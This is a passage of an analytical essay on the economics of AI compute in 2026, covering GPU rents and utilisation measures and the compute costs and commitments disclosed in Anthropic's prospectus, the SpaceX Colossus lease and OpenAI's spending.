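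Brightman relied on spot rents from a weak part of the market, while a16z's comparison can look very strong if its prices come from a shortage. Neither shows how fast chips lose value in a normal market.

### Durable chips or a temporary shortage?

The chips are physically durable, and plenty of work still suits them, but much of their 2026 value came from the shortage. Used A100 cards were cheap even though working A100s rented well. If the launch price was as high as $20,000, a used card cost about $3,200, which an A100 earned in five months of rent after running costs. Customers were probably short of working servers with power, rather than old chips.

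B200 rents support the same conclusion. At the prices above, a B200 with a four-year life costs about $3.91 per rented hour, or about $4.25 with a share of the building, but it rented for $6.35. If enough new chips arrived to bring its rent down to cost, an H100 would have to rent for about $1.87, 32% less than in October, to match the B200's price for 16-bit computing. To match it for agentic inference, the H100's rent would have to fall to roughly 85 cents.

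How soon that happens depends on whether supply outgrows demand. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note signs that this growth is slowing, but the signs aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimates that global inference capacity is more than tripling each year. Its proxies for token demand, which it calls imperfect, appear to be growing faster than that, so the shortage could continue.

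Old chips are a small part of this supply. If sales had always grown 2.5-fold every year, chips more than three years old would provide about 6% of all computing power. Their owners can't do much to relieve a shortage or prevent a glut, and the rents they can charge depend almost entirely on how scarce newer chips are.

With capacity growing this fast, a glut could form even while demand is rising. Suppose supply and demand start equal, and over the next year capacity grows to 2.5 times its size while demand only doubles. A fifth of capacity would then be surplus, equal to the combined capacity of all chips more than about 21 months old.

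In a severe glut, B200 owners would accept any rent above the 53 cents an hour they spend on power and upkeep. An H100 would have to rent for 23 cents an hour to match the B200's price per FLOP, but it costs 36 cents an hour to run. Owners would switch off working A100s and H100s unless a customer had already committed to pay for them or had a job that a newer chip couldn't do more cheaply.

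## How fully are AI chips used?

In 2026, customers struggled to find GPUs to rent while many rented GPUs were idle. Occupancy can be high even when many GPUs are idle, because it counts every GPU-hour that customers have rented or reserved, used or not. Busy time is a stricter measure, the share of rented hours in which the GPU is running a job. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is stricter still, because it compares useful arithmetic with the chip's peak speed.

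If customers rent 90% of the GPU-hours, the GPUs are busy for 80% of the rented time, and they reach 35% MFU while busy, the fleet does 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.35 ≈ 25% of the arithmetic it could do in theory. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025), a paper on Google's TPUs, similarly divides efficiency into scheduling, runtime and program "goodput" so that engineers can see where the losses occur.

The owner bears the first loss and the customer bears the other two. In this example, a customer gets 28% of peak arithmetic from the hours it pays for. But published figures are hard to combine this way because some MFU figures already include the time when chips were stopped.

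### Occupancy

CoreWeave's average A100 price rose during 2025, which suggests that few of its A100s were unrented. A provider with many unrented five-year-old GPUs would have struggled to charge more for them. CoreWeave's backlog is a poor guide to occupancy, because it includes future revenue from capacity that the company had yet to build.

Evidence from early 2026 is stronger. SemiAnalysis found on-demand GPUs sold out and reported around March that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some had renewed H100 contracts for four more years. Close to 100% of rentable GPUs were probably rented out that spring. By late November, some start-ups were renting out servers they didn't need, so this may no longer have been true.

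The best measured data come from Alibaba's internal cloud. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) studied 155,410 GPUs over six months of 2025. High-priority jobs occupied 68% of capacity. Adding cheaper jobs that Alibaba could interrupt raised the occupied share to 93%. For the H800, a version of the H100 made for China, it rose from 55% to 87%.

Some of the remaining GPUs were free but unusable for certain jobs. A job that needed eight GPUs and 128 CPU cores in one server couldn't use 28% of the idle GPUs, mainly because their servers had run out of CPU cores. The idle A100s could have hosted eight jobs of 128 GPUs each, but none if all 128 had to share a network switch. Large training jobs often ask for a shared switch because it speeds up communication between GPUs. A provider can therefore turn away a large customer while thousands of its GPUs are idle.

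### Busy time

Two measures of how busy the same chips are can differ widely. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers 4,704 A100s that Shanghai AI Laboratory used from March to August 2023. The median "GPU utilisation" was 97% in one cluster and 99% in the other. But NVIDIA's standard metric of that name counts a chip as busy whenever any program is running on it, even if the program uses only one of the A100's 108 processing units, or streaming multiprocessors (SMs). Median SM activity, which averages over all the SMs, was about 40%. Around 30% of the GPUs were idle.

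Even SM activity overstates useful work, because a unit counts as active while it waits for data. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) adds that "SM utilization" in one NVIDIA tool is a different metric, and that a high reading doesn't mean the chip is doing useful matrix multiplication.

The table compares the Shanghai and Alibaba data with two smaller samples. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides one from Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The other is from a university cluster described in *DeepShare* (2026).

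| Sample | Period | Method | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, 4,704 A100s | March–August 2023 | Chip readings every 15 seconds | Median SM activity about 40% |
| Alibaba, user-facing inference | Six months of 2025 | Readings every 20 seconds | Median SM utilisation 6% |
| Ant Group, 1,100 H20s running little-used models | One week (published November 2026) | Request times, to the second | Idle about 48% of the time |
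| University, 219 V100s and A100s | One week (published September 2026) | Chip readings | Average compute utilisation 19.8% |

None of these samples shows how busy a frontier developer's main training cluster is. Alibaba's data exclude the pretraining of its largest models, which runs on separate clusters. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a cluster that one customer used to develop language models, found that large jobs kept their GPUs busy while small jobs mostly didn't. The large jobs also took most of the GPU time. In the newer Shanghai cluster, pretraining made up 3.2% of jobs but 94% of GPU time.

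Statistics that count every job equally make waste look worse than it is. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) found that half the jobs on a research cluster averaged below 5% SM utilisation, but a ten-minute test counts as much in that figure as a month of training. Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, found that 52.7% of 40 million job records from Alibaba never became ready to run after receiving GPUs. That figure doesn't measure the share of GPU time wasted. About 80% of the records they modelled were batch inference, and only 42% of those became ready, compared with 92% of training records.

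### Why rented chips sit idle

Ant Group's data show that a chip can be fully reserved but mostly idle. Shi and colleagues identified about 1,000 services that received few requests and together held about 4,000 GPUs. About 3,000 of those GPUs received no requests at all. Ant Group kept the services running so that engineers could return to an older version or test it later. The other GPUs in the table had customers, but with long gaps between requests.

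Lending a GPU out during these gaps is difficult because loading a large model can take more than four minutes, and the next user won't wait that long. Shi and colleagues calculate that Ant Group could lend out only 8% of the GPU time if restarting a model took four minutes. Keeping the idle model in the server's main memory cuts the restart to about five seconds and raises the share to 38–46%. These are upper limits from a simulation, and they apply only to services chosen for their low traffic.

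Alibaba's users told Li and colleagues that they reserve extra GPUs for daily peaks, breakdowns and special events. These reserves can be worth their cost. Alibaba pays users a rebate for temporarily releasing GPUs. This frees as many as 10,000 GPU-hours around midnight, and other jobs use about 90% of the released time.

Fear of a shortage is another reason to hold on to GPUs. At the March 2026 contract price of $2.35 an hour, an idle H100 cost about $1,700 a month, but a customer who gave it up might not have found another. SemiAnalysis found that on-demand customers were refusing to release their GPUs. A shortage can therefore push occupancy towards 100% while busy time falls.

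Companies outside the AI industry seem to have the most idle chips. 机器之心's *意外！79%企业GPU利用率竟不足一半* (2026) reports a VentureBeat survey of 385 people at organisations with at least 100 employees, conducted between July and September 2026. Of these, 79% said their GPUs were idle at least half the time. Many companies had bought GPUs because they feared missing out, then found that their staff preferred models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which the companies couldn't run on their own hardware.

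The survey gives a company with 16 GPUs as much weight as one with 16,000, so it can't show what share of all GPUs is idle. Zhang and Liao cite an even lower figure from Cast AI, an average utilisation of 5% across more than 23,000 business computing clusters. Cast AI and ScaleOps both sell software that reduces such waste. In Stevens (2026), *Poor resource utilization leaves AI capacity idle amid shortages*, Gilad Elyashar of ScaleOps also complained that paid-for capacity sits idle. I find it believable that utilisation is low, but I'd put little weight on the exact numbers.

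### Model FLOP utilisation in pretraining

In pretraining, a model learns from a huge, fixed body of text, which developers can divide into large, equal batches in advance. This makes it relatively easy to keep the chips calculating. Meta's Llama 3 paper reported an MFU of 38–43% on 8,192 to 16,384 H100s, measured against their dense 16-bit speed. Meta also reported that the largest model took 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and about 30.8 million GPU-hours. These totals imply an average MFU of about 35%, presumably lower because some of the hours went to interruptions and other work.

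In spring 2026, The Information reported a much lower figure for xAI, now called SpaceXAI. Its MFU had recently been around 11% on about 500,000 GPUs, according to someone who had seen the data in an internal memo. A researcher at a rival called this "appallingly low", but said that most of xAI's competitors struggled to exceed 40%.

The two percentages may not measure the same thing. The Information attributes the low figure to researchers training in bursts and then stopping to study the results, which lowers how much of the time the chips are busy rather than the speed of a running job. If xAI's chips reached 35% MFU while running, an overall figure of 11% would mean they ran only 31% of the time. Tom's Hardware says instead that faster GB200s had to wait for slower H100s in the same cluster, which would lower MFU during the run.

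Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* compares xAI's reported 11% with 43–46% at Meta and Google. The Meta and Google figures match the best Llama 3 result and the 46% that Google reported for its PaLM model in 2022, so they may come from individual training runs rather than whole fleets. Internal figures can also mislead. Some xAI teams reran finished tests to make their usage look higher, according to *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (2026), a summary of The Information's reporting.

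MFU also depends on which peak speed is used to calculate it. An H100 doing 400 trillion useful FLOP per second has an MFU of about 40% against its 16-bit peak but 20% against its 8-bit peak. A developer that switches to 8-bit training can therefore train faster but report a lower MFU.

### Why inference and reinforcement learning score lower

Inference often has a low MFU because chips spend much of the time waiting for data from memory. For each token, a chip does about two FLOP with every weight (a number the model learned in training) it reads. A 16-bit weight is two bytes, so serving one user takes about one FLOP per byte read. An H100 can do about 300 FLOP in the time it takes to read a byte, so serving one user can use only about 0.3% of its peak compute.

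Serving many users together helps because the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. But each conversation also takes up memory, and larger groups can make users wait longer. In Li and colleagues' data, inference with generative models filled 94% of GPU memory while using only 5% of SM capacity.

Low MFU in inference does not necessarily mean a chip is being wasted. The H20, a chip NVIDIA designed for China, can do only 37 FLOP per byte read. On work limited by memory bandwidth, its MFU would be about eight times that of an H100, but it would not produce eight times as many tokens. Tokens per dollar is a more useful measure for inference.

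Reinforcement learning combines inference with training. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the developer trains the model on the results. Training may have to wait for the slowest attempts. After each training step, the developer also has to send the new weights, often tens of gigabytes, to all the GPUs that generate attempts. Scoring can leave GPUs idle as well. When Shanghai AI Laboratory tested a model on coding problems, which involves similar steps, 19% of the time went to checking the model's programs while the GPU did nothing.

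If generating attempts takes 70% of a run's GPU time at 5% MFU and training takes the other 30% at 40% MFU, the overall MFU is 15.5%. These inputs are illustrative, but a developer's average MFU can fall in this way when it does more reinforcement learning, even if its engineering hasn't become worse.

### Are usage limits a sign of full capacity?

In late March 2026, some heavy users of Anthropic's Claude reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers that their sessions would use up the limits faster at peak times. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim said that a subscriber who uses AI ten times as much costs the provider roughly ten times as much but pays the same fee. A company might therefore limit subscribers even if it had spare chips.

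Usage limits that tighten at peak times are better evidence of a shortage, but only during those hours. Chips that serve users by day can do other work at night, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours. The shortage also varied between companies. When Anthropic capped usage at peak times, OpenAI said it would double its own limits.

Anthropic had partly chosen the risk of running short of compute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, which could bankrupt the company if demand fell short. A developer that buys cautiously will run out more often when demand jumps, so usage limits can reflect its purchasing decisions as well as market conditions.

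High prices are stronger evidence that few suitable GPUs sit idle. In an article on SpaceX's plans for 2027, SemiAnalysis put the price of large amounts of compute available soon at up to $50 billion per gigawatt per year. At about 480,000 GPUs per gigawatt, that is nearly $12 per GPU-hour. Customers would be unlikely to pay that much if they could easily find idle GPUs that met their needs.

Yet some GPU owners and renters clearly had more GPUs than they needed. Some customers were subletting parts of their clusters in early 2026, and SpaceX rented its Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic. But other customers wanted this spare capacity, and deals like these move GPUs to those who will use them more. Spare capacity that nobody would rent, even at a lower price, would be much stronger evidence of a glut.

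### What better use is worth

Raising MFU from 30% to 45% gives 50% more training compute for the same rent. The table shows how much training compute $100 million would buy at the October 2026 H100 rent of $2.74 an hour, if the GPUs were busy all the time. The last column gives the rent at which a developer at 30% MFU could buy the same amount of compute with the same budget.

| MFU | Training compute for $100 million | Equivalent rent at 30% MFU |
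| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 3.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | $2.74 |
| 35% | 4.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | $2.35 |
| 40% | 5.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | $2.06 |
| 45% | 5.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | $1.83 |

A company starting at 11% could gain much more. Raising the utilization of 500,000 GPUs from 11% to 40% would add as much useful arithmetic as buying another 1.3 million GPUs and running them at 11%. According to Wccftech, xAI's target is 50%.

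Developers already near 40% utilization have less room to improve, and reaching 50% would give them 25% more compute. Better training software made one 2,048-GPU run in Shanghai about 16% faster. NVIDIA claims that failures and restarts use 10% of a data center's power (Cawley, 2026, *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed for actual*). If they waste a similar share of computing time, preventing all of them would increase useful output by about 11%.

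Utilization has more room to rise in inference for models with irregular demand. Tom's Hardware reports that Alibaba cut the number of H20 GPUs serving one group of models from 1,192 to 213 by letting several models share each GPU. Sharing would help much less for a model that already keeps its GPUs fully used.

These gains are large but can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chip sales grows 2.5-fold each year. At that rate, a 50% improvement in MFU equals about five months of growth. Putting idle GPUs back to work would also give a one-time gain, equal to about five weeks of growth if customers released a tenth of all capacity.

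Little of that released capacity would suit the largest training runs, which need many thousands of similar chips on one fast network. Idle GPUs in company clusters and little-used services are scattered and often older. They could still take over smaller jobs and some inference, which would lower rental prices.

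## What do AI companies' filings reveal about the cost of frontier compute?

Most rental indexes track new contracts for fairly small clusters. The best public record of what a frontier developer pays for all its compute is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic filed this prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, 2026, before offering shares to the public, and amended it three times in November. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so its figures deserve more trust than leaked ones, but the 2026 figures are unaudited.

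### Anthropic's compute bill

The table follows Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure since early 2025.

| Period | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue | Compute per dollar of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half of 2025 | $2.3 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.09 |
| All of 2025 | $7.3 billion | $4.6 billion | $1.59 |
| January–March 2026 | $3.3 billion | $4.7 billion | $0.71 |
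| April–June 2026 | $5.6 billion | $11.6 billion | $0.48 |
| July–September 2026 | Nearly $10 billion | $17.0 billion | About $0.59 |

The 2025 figures come from a draft of the prospectus that The Wall Street Journal saw and Parekh summarised. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the second-quarter figures. Subtracting that quarter's compute from the $8.945 billion in *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) leaves $3.3 billion for the first quarter. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026) gives the third-quarter compute figure.

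Anthropic spent more than its entire revenue on compute in 2025 and less than half of it by spring 2026, but the share then rose again. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic attributed the change mainly to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations and $5.0 billion of compute on short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute on its multi-year contracts.

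About half of the quarter's compute bill was therefore at short-term prices. Anthropic didn't put a number on "significantly more", but we can roughly estimate the premium from July 2026 rents, when a GB300 cost about $6.75 an hour on a one-year contract and $4.00 on a six-year one. If Anthropic paid a similar premium, the same compute would have cost about $3.0 billion on long contracts, and it would have made an operating profit of roughly $1.5 billion.

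The premium also makes the compute bill a poor measure of how much compute Anthropic used. Spending rose by nearly 80% between the second and third quarters. If Anthropic bought all of its second-quarter compute at long-term prices, the amount it used rose by only about 40%.

Net losses are an even worse guide to compute costs. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, attributes a third-quarter net loss of $23.3 billion largely to computing costs. But the operating loss, which includes compute, was only $567 million. The other $22.7 billion came from items outside the company's operations.

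### Research and serving customers

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D and less than a third on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). It therefore spent less than $3.0 billion on compute to serve customers, and earned at least $5.40 in revenue for each of those dollars.

The ratio was far lower in 2025. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference that year. Its revenue was $4.6 billion, or about $1.70 for each dollar spent on inference compute.

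Some of this improvement is probably real, because better software and higher chip utilization both lower the cost of a token. But the figures for the two years may not be comparable. Epoch AI's two figures add up to $6.8 billion, $0.5 billion less than the compute and infrastructure total in the draft prospectus, so the press reports may have used a different definition.

The split for 2026 is an estimate, and I'd trust it less than the total. Training and serving share some chips, and a company has to decide how to account for the hours when reserved chips sit idle. Charging more of those hours to R&D makes selling tokens look more profitable, which investors want to see before a share sale.

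### Leases instead of useful lives

When Anthropic rents chips, the owner chooses their useful life. The closest equivalent for Anthropic is the length of its contracts. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a five-year lease on more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. That lease does not include the data centers. At one of the sites, Anthropic's partner Fluidstack has a ten-year lease on the building, with two five-year extension options.

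Forlini reports another set of five-year leases for Anthropic Direct, a plan to rely less on the big cloud providers. Partners will find the sites and electricity and run the data centers, and Anthropic will lease the compute. The rent comes to $125.2 billion before interest.

Five years is close to the useful life that most hyperscalers assume for their own servers. By signing for that long, Anthropic has accepted much of the risk that the chips will be outdated by the fourth or fifth year, since it can't return them early if better ones go on sale.

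Long leases could also change how compute appears in the accounts. A five-year lease covers most of the life of a rack that lasts six years, so it may count as a finance lease. Anthropic would then record the racks as an asset and report part of their cost as interest. Its operating expenses would look lower than if it had rented the same chips by the hour, so anyone comparing them with 2026 would need to correct for the difference in accounting.

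### Which total is right?

Between September and November 2026, news reports put Anthropic's future compute commitments at between $450 billion and $900.9 billion. The highest figure comes from the November 10 amendment, covered in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The totals differ mostly because they include different things.

| Total | Date and source | What it includes |
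| --- | --- | --- |
| $517 billion | September 2026, The Information, via Parekh | A tally of Anthropic's compute deals |
| About $450 billion | October draft, via Parekh | Cloud agreements only |
| Over $600 billion | Same draft | Cloud agreements plus TPUs leased through Broadcom |
| Up to $750 billion | Same draft | All of these plus deals still under negotiation |
| $542–567 billion | October 26 prospectus, via Forlini | $417 billion of deals starting in 2026–2027 and $125–150 billion starting in 2028–2031 |
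| About $800 billion | October 26 prospectus, via Downing | TPU and GPU contracts |
| $895.4 billion | November 2 amendment, via Rijo | Purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September 30 |
| $900.9 billion | November 10 amendment, via EconoTimes | Purchase and lease obligations, updated |

Forlini's and Downing's totals are the hardest to reconcile because both describe the October 26 prospectus. Forlini presents $542–567 billion as the total, but the description, with start dates and terms of one to 20 years, resembles the note in which companies list leases that haven't begun. If the figure covers only leases, adding the purchase commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which were roughly $255–270 billion in October, would bring the total to about $800–835 billion and match Downing's. This explanation is inferred from the arithmetic, and some contracts could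 be in both groups.

The commitment to Google's cloud rose from $111 billion in the draft to $114.5 billion in the October 26 filing and $121.3 billion a week later. The commitment to Microsoft's cloud grew from $31 billion in the draft to $44.9 billion. The November totals also include deals signed after September 30, presumably including some that the draft described as under negotiation.

The $900.9 billion figure is the right one for most purposes, but it isn't a compute budget. "Substantially all" of the November 2 total was for compute and infrastructure, a category that includes buildings as well as chips.

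### When the money is due

According to EconoTimes, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045.

| Period | Amount | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2026 – September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 – December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031–2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

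Half the headline total is therefore due more than four years from now. The payments that run into the 2040s are probably for buildings and power, since few chips from 2026 will still be in use then. Payments drop after 2030 because Anthropic hasn't yet signed most of the contracts for those years, so the drop doesn't mean that it plans to spend less.

Even so, the first year's payments slightly exceed Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of about $68 billion. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, sets out a plan to sell 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. Even at the top price, the sale would raise $62.5 billion before fees, less than a year's committed payments.

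Delays could push some payments back, because Anthropic pays only as the clouds deliver the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Parekh counts at least 47 large US data-center projects delayed or withdrawn by developers, or blocked by opponents, in 2026. The schedule therefore indicates what Anthropic will owe if its suppliers build on time.

### What Anthropic can cancel

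Under a take-or-pay commitment, a customer pays whether or not it uses the capacity. Sean identifies at least $276.2 billion of these commitments, or 31% of $900.9 billion. Google accounts for $121.3 billion, Amazon for $110.0 billion and Microsoft for $44.9 billion.

The true share is probably much higher. Sean's figure covers only three suppliers, and Parekh writes that most of the $450 billion of cloud agreements in the draft were noncancelable. Long leases on equipment and data centers usually bind the tenant too. But EconoTimes reports only that "some" agreements may require payment for unused capacity, and the evidence doesn't support a more exact percentage.

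At least two contracts can be ended early. According to Parekh, Anthropic can leave a $45 billion deal with the neocloud Nscale in circumstances tied to a large project in West Virginia. SpaceX disclosed in its May 2026 prospectus that either it or Anthropic could end their lease on 90 days' notice, according to the asset manager inter.capital.

Anthropic's customers have made much weaker commitments. Rubio-Licht quotes the company's warning that its revenue is "primarily consumption-based" and that much of it is not under long-term contract. Two customers provided around a fifth of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Parekh. If they left, Anthropic would still owe nearly all of its compute bill.

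Dario Amodei said at the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its capacity around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. If Anthropic still followed this rule in late 2026, its managers believed it could pay these bills even if demand fell short of their expectations. Outsiders can't check that belief without knowing the company's forecast.

### What SpaceX charged per chip

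Few large compute contracts become public, but the SpaceX lease lets us estimate what a frontier developer pays per GPU-hour. SpaceX disclosed in a filing that the price is $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or $15 billion a year. Windows Report's *Anthropic Reportedly Paying SpaceX $15 Billion Per Year* gives the same figures.

The lease included all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data center in Memphis. A news summary, *Anthropic’s growth is outrunning its compute*, lists 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs there. A month has about 730 hours, so the implied price is:

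$1.25 billion ÷ (220,000 × 730) = $7.78 per GPU-hour

When the lease became public in May 2026, H100s rented for about $2.64 an hour and B200s for perhaps $5.40, according to neocloud indexes. By this calculation, Anthropic was paying well above the market rate for either chip.

In a summary of Epoch AI's research, clawdbytes (2026) puts Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100-equivalents but adds that Anthropic's lease also covered part of Colossus 2, a newer data center. The answer depends heavily on the size of that part.

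| Chips counted | Implied price per hour |
| --- | --- |
| Colossus 1, 220,000 GPUs | $7.78 per GPU |
| Colossus 1, 300,000 H100-equivalents | $5.71 per H100-equivalent |
| Colossus 1 plus 350,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 | $2.63 per H100-equivalent |

The last row shows how much of Colossus 2 the lease would have to include for Anthropic to have paid the market rate for an H100. That portion would have more computing power than all of Colossus 1, which seems a lot for "part" of a site but isn't impossible.

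Other things could distort the result as well:

- Anthropic wanted the chips within a month, and a customer in a hurry pays more. The right to leave after 90 days is also worth paying for.
- H100-equivalents count arithmetic and ignore memory, so they undervalue H200s, which rent for more than H100s.
- If some chips arrived late or were out of service, Anthropic got fewer working hours for the same fee.
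- The fee may cover storage, networking or staff that a small customer would pay for separately.

The $5.71 figure is best treated as an upper limit. The lease was probably expensive, because Anthropic itself said short-term compute costs much more, but the figure isn't proof that Anthropic overpaid.

Forlini reports that deals made between May and October 2026 gave Anthropic access to up to $120.5 billion of SpaceX compute through 2029, compared with a maximum of $45 billion under the May terms. The monthly payments of $3.1 billion due from December are consistent with this total, since 37 payments by the end of 2029 would come to about $115 billion. By November, large customers were paying SpaceX roughly $10–12 an hour per Blackwell chip. At that price, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 350,000 to 425,000 Blackwells if the whole fee were for them.

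It isn't clear how much of the $120.5 billion is firm. If the 90-day exit also applies to the later deals, Anthropic is committed to only about $9 billion of it at any time. SpaceX could use the same clause to leave, so Anthropic could lose a large part of its compute at short notice.

### Long contracts are far cheaper

Dividing a contract's cost by its power capacity gives another comparison, which also works for chips that have no public rental price.

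| Deal | Reported terms | Implied cost per gigawatt per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX (May 2026) | $15 billion a year for 0.3 gigawatts plus part of Colossus 2 | Less than $50 billion |
| TPU systems and data centers | Five-year and ten-year leases | About $10 billion, before power and upkeep |
| Amazon (April 2026) | Over $100 billion in ten years for up to 5 gigawatts | $2 billion, if all 5 gigawatts ran for ten years |

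The TPU figure is based on the debt repayments owed to lenders. Epoch AI reports that lenders committed $34.5 billion for just over a gigawatt of systems. Repaying this over five years at about 6% interest costs $8.2 billion a year. The data centers needed about $10.6 billion of debt per gigawatt, which adds $1.6 billion a year if repaid over ten years at 7.75%, the rate on one of the projects. The result is in the middle of Epoch AI's range of $7–13 billion for a gigawatt data center, but it excludes the developers' own money and any profit for Fluidstack.

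The Amazon figure of $2 billion per gigawatt per year can't be the real price. *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (Axios, 2026) reports a commitment of "more than" $100 billion for "up to" 5 gigawatts. Amazon's own chips may be cheaper than NVIDIA's, but no plausible saving would bring the price that low. At $10 billion per gigawatt per year, $100 billion would pay for one gigawatt over the ten years, or all five for only two. Either the capacity will arrive slowly and stay well below 5 gigawatts for most of the period, or Anthropic will end up paying much more than $100 billion.

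Comparing the SpaceX lease with the TPU leases is more useful. Even if the Colossus 2 share doubled the power in the SpaceX lease, the price would be $25 billion per gigawatt, about two and a half times that of the TPU leases. Some of the gap reflects power, upkeep and different chips. Much of the rest is presumably what Anthropic paid to get compute in 2026 instead of waiting.

### SpaceX's side of the lease

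The lease became a large source of income for SpaceX. Parekh reports that in October 2026 the company announced its first profit since going public in June, driven by its AI business.

By a rough estimate, rent of $15 billion a year would cover the purchase price of the GPUs in about 18 months, before running costs and interest, which is why the business could become profitable so quickly. Colossus 1 would have cost about $11 billion at $50,000 per installed GPU. If Colossus 2's share was 350,000 H100-equivalents of Blackwell chips, or about 150,000 GPUs, it would have cost another $11 billion at $75,000 each.

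SpaceX would earn far less at ordinary rental prices, and its customers can leave within months. Its profit is good evidence of how scarce compute was in 2026, but it doesn't help much in predicting what the same chips will earn in 2028.

### OpenAI

The public evidence on OpenAI's compute spending comes from court testimony and the press instead of a prospectus. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That implies it spent about $17 billion in 2025, more than twice Anthropic's $7.3 billion.

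Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. If the fleet grew three- to fourfold during the year, it averaged roughly 0.9 to 1.0 million. Spending $17 billion on that many chips works out to an average price of about $1.85 to $2.10 per H100-equivalent per hour. The price could be as low as $1.40 or as high as $2.70 if the actual fleet size was near either end of Epoch's range.

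That is close to the price of a one-year H100 contract in 2025 and far below the upper limit for the SpaceX lease. It also fits with how OpenAI buys compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long-term contracts, so the chips stay in its fleet for several years.

Forecasts of compute spending went out of date quickly. In April, Kim (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI and Anthropic together expected to spend nearly $65 billion that year on training and running models. Subtracting Brockman's $50 billion for OpenAI leaves about $15 billion for Anthropic, which had spent nearly $19 billion by the end of September. The two forecasts may define compute differently, but Anthropic spent more than it had expected to in the spring.

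The size of OpenAI's long-term commitments is less certain than that of Anthropic's. In September, Parekh compared The Information's figure of $517 billion for Anthropic with $750 billion for OpenAI. After the November amendments to Anthropic's filing, its total was over $380 billion higher, partly because it had signed more deals and partly because the filing was more complete. OpenAI's figure could change just as much if it publishes a prospectus.

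### How fast spending is growing

Josh You estimates that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI (Epoch AI, November 18, 2026). For Anthropic, he compares spending of $433 million in 2023 with nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of almost $40 billion.

The end points alone give a similar growth rate. Spending rose about 92-fold in the little over three years between the middle of 2023 and the middle of that quarter, or 4.3 times a year. Comparing two half-years, which needs no annualizing, gives 3.9 times, from $2.3 billion in early 2025 to $8.9 billion in early 2026.

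Growth in spending understates growth in compute over several years because each dollar buys more computing over time, but it may have overstated growth in compute in 2026. From 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's spending grew at a rate of about 4.5 times a year, or 3.7 times without the illustrative premium on short-term compute.

If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would need about $100 billion of compute between October 2026 and September 2027. Its payment schedule shows commitments of $70.7 billion, enough for growth of about 2.4 times. To stay on trend, the company would have to buy another $30 billion of compute within months, probably at short-notice prices like those that produced its third-quarter loss. Spending growth may therefore slow in 2027, though Anthropic has repeatedly signed large deals at short notice.

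### Why none of this is the cost of a training run

News reports often overstate what a developer spent to train its latest model, because they count its entire compute bill. That bill also covers inference, and most R&D compute probably goes to experiments.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes how researchers come up with ideas and use compute to test them. In one model the paper uses, software progress is proportional to labor<sup>0.55</sup> × R&D compute<sup>0.45</sup>, so doubling the compute with the same staff would speed up progress by about 37%. If AI makes researchers more productive, they also have more ideas to test, which gives a developer a reason to spend more on experiments. The exponents are assumptions, but this reasoning suggests that final training runs needn't take a growing share of the budget.

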